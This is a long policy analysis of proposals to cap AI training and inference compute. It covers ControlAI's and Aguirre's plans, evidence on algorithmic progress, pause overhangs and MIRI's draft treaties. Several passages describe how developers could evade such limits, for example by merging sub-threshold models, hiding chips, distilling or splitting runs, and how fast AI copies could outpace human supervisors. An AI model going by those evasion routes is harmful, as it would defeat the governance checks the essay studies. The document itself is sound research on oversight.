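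The post first criticises the requirement that national regulators have "adequate independence from political decision-making". Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party, and companies and local officials also put pressure on them. The post gives the example of Ant Group, a financial technology company. Regulators stopped its share sale at the last minute in 2020, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised China's financial regulation. In AI, the post predicts that small concessions, such as overlooking an under-reported training run or a manipulated test, will accumulate until a company is well on the way to superintelligence.

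The Ant case also supports the opposite conclusion. It shows that Beijing can stop one of the country's most powerful companies almost overnight, and halting a forbidden training run requires that kind of power. The treaty depends on whether the leadership wants it to hold, and a formally independent regulator could do little if it did not. The post itself recommends insisting on competence and openness to inspection instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way, with regulators inside Party-led ministries and the IAEA inspecting alongside them.

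Local government is a separate problem. Under China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and switching off monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Provinces now compete for AI companies and data centres too. A treaty could offer local authorities equipment and training, which would also give international staff a polite reason to be on site.

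The post also describes how a company might cheat by training several models, each below the licensing threshold, passing its audits, and then merging the models into something much more capable. Models merged in this way probably would not match a single run of the same total size. The trick also works only if the threshold is carelessly defined, because a regulator can count the compute of all the parts towards the merged model. Hidden chips are a more serious worry, because the plan relies on data centre operators, chipmakers and officials who may all have incentives not to cooperate.

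The hardest objection is that China or the United States could leave the treaty once it no longer suits them. China has reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but it will have less to lose by leaving as its own chip industry improves. The United States is already in that position. Countries have left arms control treaties for this reason before, the United States the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. *Local detours on a narrow path* criticises ControlAI for leaving this danger to Phase 1, when the treaty is already in place. It suggests sanctions for countries that leave and, for members, access to advanced chips, senior roles in GUARD and a share of the profits from any safe and highly capable system.

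Gideon Daniel Giftson T, another participant, reviewed all six of the plan's Phase 0 policies and similarly concluded that they give states too little reason to join. According to Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, he also found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on capabilities and no preparation for rare disasters. He proposed instead a moratorium on general AI until researchers have better tools for analysing it, with supervision starting at chip manufacture. He did not think even this would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. The reviewer at the event agreed that Phase 0's incentives for states are too weak.

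ControlAI helped organise this criticism but does not appear to have published a reply. Both critiques were written during a short competition and argue by analogy with other industries, so they identify weak points without showing how likely each is to fail. The point about incentives deserves the most weight because the two participants reached it separately and it does not depend on anything specific to Chinese politics.

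### Aguirre's two limits

In 2023, Aguirre argued that people should not, in the next few years, train neural networks that are better than nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual tasks. He compared doing so to opening a gate that nobody could close again. To prevent it, he wanted an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one network and a second limit on how fast the network may run.

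When Aguirre (2025) published *Keep the Future Human*, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI. Aguirre kept both limits and the metaphor of a gate, though the subtitle now named two gates, one to AGI and one to superintelligence. An appendix works through an example with a training limit of 10^27 FLOP and a running limit of 10^20 FLOP/s.

The first figure is a thousand times Miotti's 2023 ceiling. It was also about twice the compute used for Grok-3, the largest known training run at the time, so it would not have forced any company to withdraw a known model. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, frontier developers double their training compute about every five months, so the ceiling would soon have started to limit new training runs. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, running at 40 per cent of peak, would reach 10^27 FLOP in about nineteen days.

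A limit on the speed of inference, which means running a trained model, is the more unusual idea. A developer can get more out of a trained model by letting it work longer on each problem. Companies had begun to do this on a large scale by the time Aguirre revised his essay, with "reasoning" models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the law limited only training, developers would shift their spending to inference and recover some of the capability the training limit was meant to prevent.

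Speed also affects whether people can keep control. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow, and each copy may work many times faster than a person. If a large group of copies did a year's research in a week, human supervisors could not follow the work closely enough to notice problems. The danger would be greatest if the research was about building better AI.

Both limits depend on what the regulator counts. *Keep the Future Human* contains an unusually strict rule, which counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, back to the point where a human made a substantial contribution. A network's training compute therefore includes the preparation of its data and all later fine-tuning. If a larger model generated the text used to train a smaller one, the larger model's compute counts as well. The rule covers distillation, in which a developer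 uses a large model to train a small one, and would also cover the merged models in the Chinese scenario.

For a running model, the rule divides the compute that each new output adds by the time since the previous output. Two strangers' chats with the same model are counted separately because neither affects the other, but a thousand copies that share their results are counted together. Without this distinction the limit would be unworkable, since any popular chatbot uses an enormous amount of compute across all its users.

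The limit of 10^20 FLOP/s is still very generous. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP. A single connected project at the limit could therefore generate around 120 million tokens per second, enough to run more than a million copies at 100 tokens per second each. This estimate counts only the basic arithmetic and ignores the inefficiency of real chips. A million copies working together would be a larger research staff than any company has ever had. If the main concern is very fast automated research, the running limit should be well below Aguirre's.

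*Keep the Future Human* would rely heavily on the chips themselves to enforce the limits. A remote authority, the "governor", would license a certain amount of computation for training or running a model, and the chips would need new permission once they had used it up. If each allowance were small, the governor could switch a model off by withholding the next one. The speed limit could work by letting chips communicate only with an approved list of other chips, so that nobody could join them into a larger machine.

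### Closing the gate, step by step

The example begins in the United States, where the executive branch cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request goes to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. Meanwhile, the government starts talks with other countries that host AI development, urges them to do the same, and warns that it may lift the American pause if they refuse.

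That warning is a sensible answer to the fear of stopping alone. The United States would risk a delay of some months instead of permanent defeat, and a rival that also prefers joint restraint would have a reason to join quickly. A rival that would rather win the race could still use those months to catch up. No inspectors exist at this point, so the United States would have to rely on its intelligence services to learn which kind of rival it faced.

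As worded, the request also would not cover a foreign developer that avoided the American market and used Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Including chips designed in the United States would close this gap.

In the second step, the United States would turn the request into regulation within about a year. Aguirre would require developers to register every run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. Chipmakers would have to build the means of control into their hardware, and any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from the governor. Owners of the hardware would report how much computation it performed. Software updates could add some of these controls to existing chips, but the more secure versions require new hardware.

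The third step is an agreement between the United States, China and the other countries that can manufacture advanced chips. They would create an international agency modelled on the IAEA and hold their own chipmakers to rules at least as strict as the American ones. Countries that joined would get technical help, and those that stayed out would lose access to the best chips. Starting with the chip-making countries keeps the negotiation small, and a country without a chip industry would find it very hard to build a frontier cluster against their wishes.

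The limits become binding worldwide only in the last step. The chips report to the international agency as well as to national authorities, and the agency agrees on the limits with the member states, which give them legal force. The agency can later lower the limits if training methods improve, but can raise them only with something close to a proof that the larger systems would be safe.

Each step builds on the previous one, so the American chip controls exist before anyone asks China to accept them. But the first two steps restrict the United States far more than any other country. An American president would have to hold back the country's leading companies for a year or more, relying on a negotiation that might fail, and every one of those companies would lobby against it.

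### The industry that would remain

Aguirre wants AI development to continue, but he considers systems dangerous when they combine high degrees of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Such a system could do almost any human job without supervision, and would therefore be hard to control. He hopes the industry will instead build what he calls Tool AI, which has only one or two of these qualities. For example, a program that predicts protein structures can outperform every biologist at that task but do nothing else, a self-driving car acts on its own but only on roads, and a chatbot may discuss any subject but leave decisions to its user.

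Compute limits alone would not produce that industry, since a developer might build a system with all three qualities below 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre therefore uses the limits mainly to block superintelligence and adds two other measures against AGI. Developers of systems that combine the three qualities would face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could show that they had been careless. Regulators would also demand stronger evidence of safety as a system became more autonomous, general and capable. A company could reduce both burdens by making its product narrower or more passive.

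Most companies that use AI in medicine, science, translation or driving could carry on much as before. The leading laboratories could not build AGI, which several of them say is the reason they exist. They could still sell general-purpose models up to the training limit, but investors who had funded them to build AGI would get much less than they had paid for.

| | ControlAI's plan | Aguirre's plan |
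|---|---|---|
| **Level of the ceiling** | Training licence required above 10^25 FLOP; the absolute bans concern abilities, whatever the compute | In the worked example, 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for running |
| **Duration** | At least 20 years | Indefinite |
| **Who may exceed it** | Licensed developers above 10^25 FLOP; beyond what they may build, apparently GUARD | Nobody |
| **Who decides on changes** | Expert boards at the national regulators, later an international commission | An international agency, in agreement with the member states |
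| **What remains legal** | Smaller models that respect the four prohibitions, and larger ones with a licence | Tool AI, and general-purpose models below both limits that meet liability and safety rules |

The objections about China apply less to Aguirre's plan, because an inspector can check a number of operations without trusting the judgement of a Chinese or American regulator. Even honest officials can disagree about whether a safety case is robust, which makes it easier for a dishonest one to defend a bad decision. But ControlAI's regulators could refuse a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that looked dangerous, whereas Aguirre's training limit would allow it and rely on liability and safety rules to address the danger. Governments could combine the two plans by requiring licences from 10^25 FLOP and banning all runs above 10^27.

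## Whether a fixed ceiling holds as training methods improve

A fixed ceiling of 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP allows more capable models each year, because developers keep getting more capability out of each FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues, who supported a cap, conceded in 2023 that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year.

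### What five years do to a ceiling

Miotti's draft treaty uses a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute, triples every year, then after t years a run at that ceiling does what would have taken 10^24 × 3^t FLOP with the original methods. After five years the factor is 3^5 = 243, so a lawful run can do what would originally have taken about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times the compute used for GPT-4.

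To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut the ceiling threefold every year, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP after five years. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak could exceed that limit in about four months, so inspectors who began by monitoring data centres would end up looking for individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, so the price of a given capability falls even faster than the FLOP needed to reach it.

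### How fast methods have improved

The threefold figure comes from a statistical model fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho led that study, but in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho calls one of its assumptions clearly false, namely that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Other evidence suggests faster growth, and Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

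*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability scale and uses it to compare models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so the differences between large and small ones show the effect of extra compute. Any improvement over time that compute cannot explain must come from better methods or data. The central estimate of that improvement is sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families range from 1 to 50 times a year.

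By the same calculation, capability might still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 for frontier models in recent years. A gain the size of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take nearly two years instead of one. On this estimate, a ceiling at the current frontier would slow progress by a little under half.

The highest estimates are for catching up, which means matching another developer's earlier results with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes models released between 2023 and 2025 and tracks the smallest training run that reached each score on a combined benchmark. The required compute fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the results are averaged. Results for individual score levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. A reader of the paper's forum version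 called the method unreliable because of this spread and suspected that newer models had trained more for the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute as a run of 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long training methods would have to improve, starting from GPT-4's level, before a run of that size could match GPT-4.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to match GPT-4 |
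|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 2.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All stages of training | 10× | 1.3 years |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 9 to 13 months |

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. It passed GPT-4's MMLU score 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute, an efficiency gain of just under threefold a year. However, MMLU is only one exam, and the best models were already close to full marks on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

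The relevant rate depends on where the ceiling is set. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, developers would be repeating what larger models had already done, so the catch-up rate applies. When Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, nobody had publicly exceeded it, so developers held there would have had no larger model to copy.

### Gains that appear only in large runs

All these figures rest on the assumption that methods improve as time passes. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models without individual innovations and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a factor of 100, whereas the 2024 study had implied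 a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from replacing the LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time, with the transformer, which most language models now use. Researchers began making this change around 2017. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Better balancing the size of a model with the amount of text it is trained on also helps mainly in large runs. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, these two changes explain 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

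If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from applying a few inventions at ever larger scale. A ceiling would stop that growth in scale, and Gundlach and colleagues expect that regulatory limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially. The constant threefold gain in the worked example would then be too pessimistic about how long the ceiling would hold.

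The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusion rests on a very long extrapolation, and the experiments included nothing invented after 2023. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would also allow runs far larger than the 2023 budgets in the calculation, which were around 10^22 FLOP. Developers could keep most of the transformer's advantage and look for new designs that work well at that scale.

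*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that better training methods raise efficiency 1.5 times a year for small runs and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Someone evading a cap by training in secret on a few dozen chips would therefore benefit much less from new methods than the usual estimates suggest.

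*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes frontier progress mainly to compute. The compute behind frontier models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. Under a ceiling, the less efficient developers could improve a great deal by learning the methods that the most efficient ones already use. The spread also seriously weakens FLOP as a measure of capability, since two runs of equal size in the same year can produce very different models.

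Better data is another reason to doubt that a fixed ceiling would hold. Ho notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than large-scale effects do. Companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for models. A training ceiling would not limit that spending and might encourage it.

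### Capability from outside the main run

Developers once got most of a model's ability from pre-training, the long initial run in which it learns to predict text, but reasoning models changed this. After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning: they give the model problems in mathematics or programming and reinforce the steps that lead to correct answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this improved early reasoning models' results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have.

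A ceiling on all training compute would cover reinforcement learning but not the compute a model uses to answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut run-time compute by a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If the trade-off also works in reverse, a developer limited to a tenth of the training compute could compensate with roughly three to ten times as much compute per answer. That would be far too expensive for a free chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but affordable for a laboratory that needs a few thousand very good answers. The trade-off presumably has limits, since GPT-2 would not solve research problems however long it ran.

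Distillation weakens the link further, because a small model can be trained on a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with only 3 per cent of the training compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) warns that distillation and better methods let developers improve their models without crossing legal thresholds. But distillation mostly passes on abilities that a larger model already has, which limits how much it can achieve under a ceiling. If governments adopted a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP tomorrow but left Grok 4 and its successors in use, developers could use those models as teachers and approach the present frontier with small runs, but they would need something other than distillation to go beyond it.

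### When AI systems do the research

In 2026, AI systems began to do a large share of the work that makes training more efficient. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its systems. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

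The company also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But a faster program does not necessarily use fewer operations, so some of this progress would only let a developer reach the ceiling sooner. That is a problem for inspectors, but it does not weaken the ceiling.

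Cunningham and colleagues ask whether such progress could sustain itself without more training compute or more human researchers. Better methods produce more capable AI, which finds still better methods. Progress accelerates if a 1 per cent improvement in efficiency speeds up discovery by more than 1 per cent, but slows if the gain is smaller, because each new idea is harder to find than the last.

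With the data available, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration requires research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If those 16 points produced the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. The feedback loop from AI to AI research was therefore too weak to sustain itself, even using the staff's figure, which is probably exaggerated. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their inputs are very uncertain and that the effect has been growing.

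Above the 15 per cent line, a ceiling that fell by a fixed proportion each year would eventually fall too slowly. Below it, the worked example overstates the problem if research effort stops growing, because the threefold yearly gain depended on staff and experimental compute that also grew about threefold a year. In the simplest version of the model, doubling the effort doubles the pace of discovery, and constant effort adds the same amount of efficiency every year. With constant effort, efficiency would rise about 6.5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. A ceiling on individual runs would not by itself stop research effort from growing, because companies could still hire people, buy chips and use AI systems for research.

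### What happens when a pause ends

Critics of a pause also worry about what happens when it ends. During the pause, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better training methods, but nobody would be allowed to combine them in a larger run. This accumulated potential is called an overhang. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be about 11 times as large after a two-year pause. If methods also improved threefold a year, each operation would be 9 times as productive, and the first run after the pause could have about 100 times the effective compute of the last run before it.

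Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress in several steps and could have tested each generation of models before building the next. The overhang argument is therefore about the speed of the final jump, and it holds even if models after the pause are no more capable than they would have been by that date anyway.

Supporters can reply that a ceiling also prevents some experiments, so fewer new methods accumulate. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by estimating the compute used in the original papers behind 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with hardware equal to 8 H100s. A quarter needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute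 caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, and a ceiling of 10^24 would allow 25,000 times as much in a single run. The study counts only published successes and leaves out failed attempts and later tests at full scale, both of which can use a lot of compute. The compute needed to develop a typical innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year and may reach around 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Even so, this is weak evidence that a ceiling on single runs would hold back new methods. An estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs, and a ceiling would free some of the chips used for those runs for more experiments.

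These results are compatible with Gundlach's. Researchers can discover a method with little compute and still need an enormous run to get the full benefit from it. During a pause, they would build up a stock of ideas that nobody had tested at large scale, and the first developer to try them together could be surprised by the result.

Governments could reduce the danger by lifting the cap gradually, for example by raising the ceiling threefold at a time and testing the new models before each further increase. They could also limit chip production during the pause. Neither measure helps if the agreement collapses and every country starts its largest possible training run at once. The overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a short or fragile pause than to a durable one with an orderly end.

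### Repairs and their costs

Governments could offset better training methods by lowering the ceiling regularly, but nobody knows how fast they should lower it. If they cut it threefold a year while methods improve tenfold, the largest legal run after five years will have about 400 times the effective compute of the largest at the start. If they cut it tenfold a year and methods improve only threefold, universities and small companies will soon be barred from training models weaker than those that were legal on the first day. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. They accept that models trained at that limit will become more capable, and they allow members to adjust it.

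Regular measurement of AI progress could help governments decide when to lower the ceiling. In simulations with a realistic amount of noise, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases where the pace had not changed. Such evidence may be enough to justify a meeting, but few governments would accept an automatic cut based on it.

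Regulators could also adopt Aguirre's strict counting rule, which would remove the advantage of moving work out of the main run. But developers would have to document where their training data came from, and much of the text on the internet now comes from large models. Under a strict rule, a small company's total could include computation it did not know about.

A limit on run-time compute, such as Aguirre's, would address reasoning models but would also require supervising far more machines. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a dangerous model already exists, inspectors have to watch every small cluster that could run it, and nobody can prove that all copies are gone. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent the training. Run-time limits would be easier to enforce if dangerous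 uses needed so much computation that they had to run in data centres inspectors already monitored.

The most intrusive remedy is to restrict research into better training methods, as MIRI's draft also does. Barnett thinks some restriction of this kind would be necessary to hold AI back for more than a few months. Governments might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Fairly few people can currently advance the frontier, so a rival might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme. But officials would have to decide which ideas people may pursue, and the same research that weakens a ceiling also makes ordinary AI cheaper and more energy-efficient. States would also have to let foreigners inspect classified projects. If AI systems can do the research themselves, interviewing people will achieve little, and inspectors will need to know what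 the chips are running.

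## 2025: MIRI's draft agreements

In 2025 MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published two drafts of an international agreement that would combine a low ceiling on training compute with supervision of chips and restrictions on research. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The draft, on the book's website, is a full treaty text with notes on the reasons and historical models for its articles. The writers warn that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

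In November Scher and colleagues, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published a longer and substantially revised version. An earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, had set out the team's general aim. The team wanted governments to first build an "Off Switch" (the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere) and later use it to halt frontier development.

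### From a world agency to a two-country coalition

The two drafts cover the same fifteen subjects and set the same FLOP limits, but they distribute power differently. The September treaty creates a world body, the International Superintelligence Agency. Every member state has one vote in its annual conference, and a council of 15 states makes most decisions by majority. Five of the council's seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

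The November agreement has an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body instead of such an agency. The council initially consists of the United States and China, which must both agree to every new measure. The technical body keeps the records and proposes changes to the limits. Each country also runs its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and receives everything the technical body learns. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on checking compliance themselves, and they think a small council can react faster.

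| | Treaty of September 2025 | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Council** | 15 states, mostly by majority vote | The United States and China at first, by consensus |
| **Approval of medium-sized training runs** | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| **Inspection of a suspected secret site** | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
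| **Restricted research** | Anything that makes frontier methods more capable or efficient, and all approaches to AI other than machine learning | Work that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| **Amendments** | Any state may propose one, and any state may block it | The council proposes and adopts them |
| **Who pays** | All members | Members of the council |

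The consensus rule seriously weakens inspections because either country can veto them. If American intelligence finds a suspicious building in China, China can block the inspection, and the United States can do the same for a site in Nevada. Under the September treaty, neither country could block an inspection alone. Independent spying partly makes up for the veto, but it cannot always establish what the chips inside a building are doing.

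Other countries would have little say. They could attend some council meetings by invitation and recommend amendments, which the council could ignore. The council may admit more members, but Scher and colleagues expect other powerful states to join only if it suits their interests. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but could not easily sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

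MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to wartime alliances between rivals. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. At the peak of the Second World War, the United States was spending more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP on the war, so governments can bear very large costs when they believe a threat is real. But those allies faced a visible army, whereas governments disagree about whether superintelligence is a threat at all. Also, by MIRI's dates, none of the seven alliances lasted more than ten years, and the halt might have to last for decades.

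### The limits on training

Article I bans developing or deploying superintelligence. Article II defines it as an AI so much more capable than people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a finished system meets that definition, so the agreement presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

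| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited | More than 73 days |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

The times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. In the monitored band, the developer must hand over its code, give officials supervised access to its data and estimate the total FLOP before training starts. During training, officials may ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model's abilities or behaviour worry them. The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, even above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China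 objects.

The agreement also closes a gap in Miotti's treaty, which counted only operations on 32-bit numbers. The agreement counts all operations, in whatever number format the developer used, or their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI limits compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, but nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Formulas called scaling laws predict how a model's errors in guessing text will shrink as training compute grows. They don't predict at what point the model could automate AI research, and they assume that methods and data stay the same.

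AI companies had said they could no longer rule out that their models would substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had said it planned to develop an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Given this uncertainty, MIRI wanted a wide safety margin. It also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than in 2025. MIRI admits that this limit is a gamble, because superintelligence might need less compute.

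The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident. Models of that size had so far appeared harmless. Officials could test models in the monitored band to see whether training methods were still improving despite the ban.

### Below the frontier of 2025

MIRI describes the ceiling as a little below the training compute of some near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Both used unusually little compute for near-frontier models. GPT-4, already two years old, had used about 21 times the ceiling, and Grok 4 about 500 times. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025.

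The proposed ceiling is far below models that MIRI itself does not think pose the danger the agreement is meant to prevent, and critics can fairly ask why. One reader argued that training runs below the existing frontier should stay legal, since even the largest so far had not caused a catastrophe. MIRI's answer depends on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 5.7 years. If it grows tenfold a year, that would take 2.7 years. A ceiling at the frontier would leave no such margin. However, if the research restrictions worked, much of the margin would be unnecessary, and the world would be giving up useful models for little extra safety.

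Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted arms limits below what they already had. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to retire more than 4,000 warheads each.

People could keep using models trained before the agreement, so AI companies would not have to scrap them. Miotti's treaty, which set the same ceiling, would have banned possessing them. Scher and colleagues consider such a ban impractical for models whose developers have published the weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), since anyone may have a copy.

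To prevent large changes to existing models, they set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which here means any further training of an existing model. They do not explain why the limit is not somewhat higher or lower. It would allow Llama 3.1 405B to be trained on about 41 billion more tokens, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the original run. As worded, the limit applies to each run, so a developer could try several runs in a row just below it. Each run would fall in the monitored band, so inspectors would have to notice the pattern and refuse approval.

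### Registering sixteen chips

Under Articles V to VII, anyone who owns a cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors can check what the chips are doing. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a task or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary internet connections.

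The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Sixteen unregistered H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough to make cheating impractical. The reader who wanted a higher training ceiling also wanted to allow clusters of about 64 H100s, because 16 would take nearly 2,000 years to repeat the largest known training run. MIRI replied that the disagreement was really about the training ceiling.

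A lower limit would catch more cheating but be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Article V gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. Under the timetable in the appendix, they are not expected to finish registering the 16-chip clusters until the second year, so a government could miss the 120-day deadline without trying to cheat.

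Companies could continue to own their large data centres and keep them where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Factories could continue to make AI chips under supervision, though the council could limit how many they make each year to prevent countries from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

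Scher and colleagues considered a stricter alternative, in which governments would destroy the existing AI chips and close the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Under the draft agreement, which keeps the chips, it might need very little time, so other countries might have little warning. They rejected the stricter version because people would lose the benefits of current AI, such as today's chatbots, and because they think governments can track the chips.

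### Restrictions on research

Articles VIII and IX restrict research that could make the ceiling ineffective. They cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would classify each topic as either banned or controlled, and researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. Nobody in a member state could fund, teach, publish or help with banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

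The technical body would keep a list of approved techniques for training runs in the monitored band. The September treaty has no such list. Developers could not use a new method in these runs until officials had added it to the list. This would give researchers less reason to break the rules, since they could use an illegal discovery only in small or secret runs.

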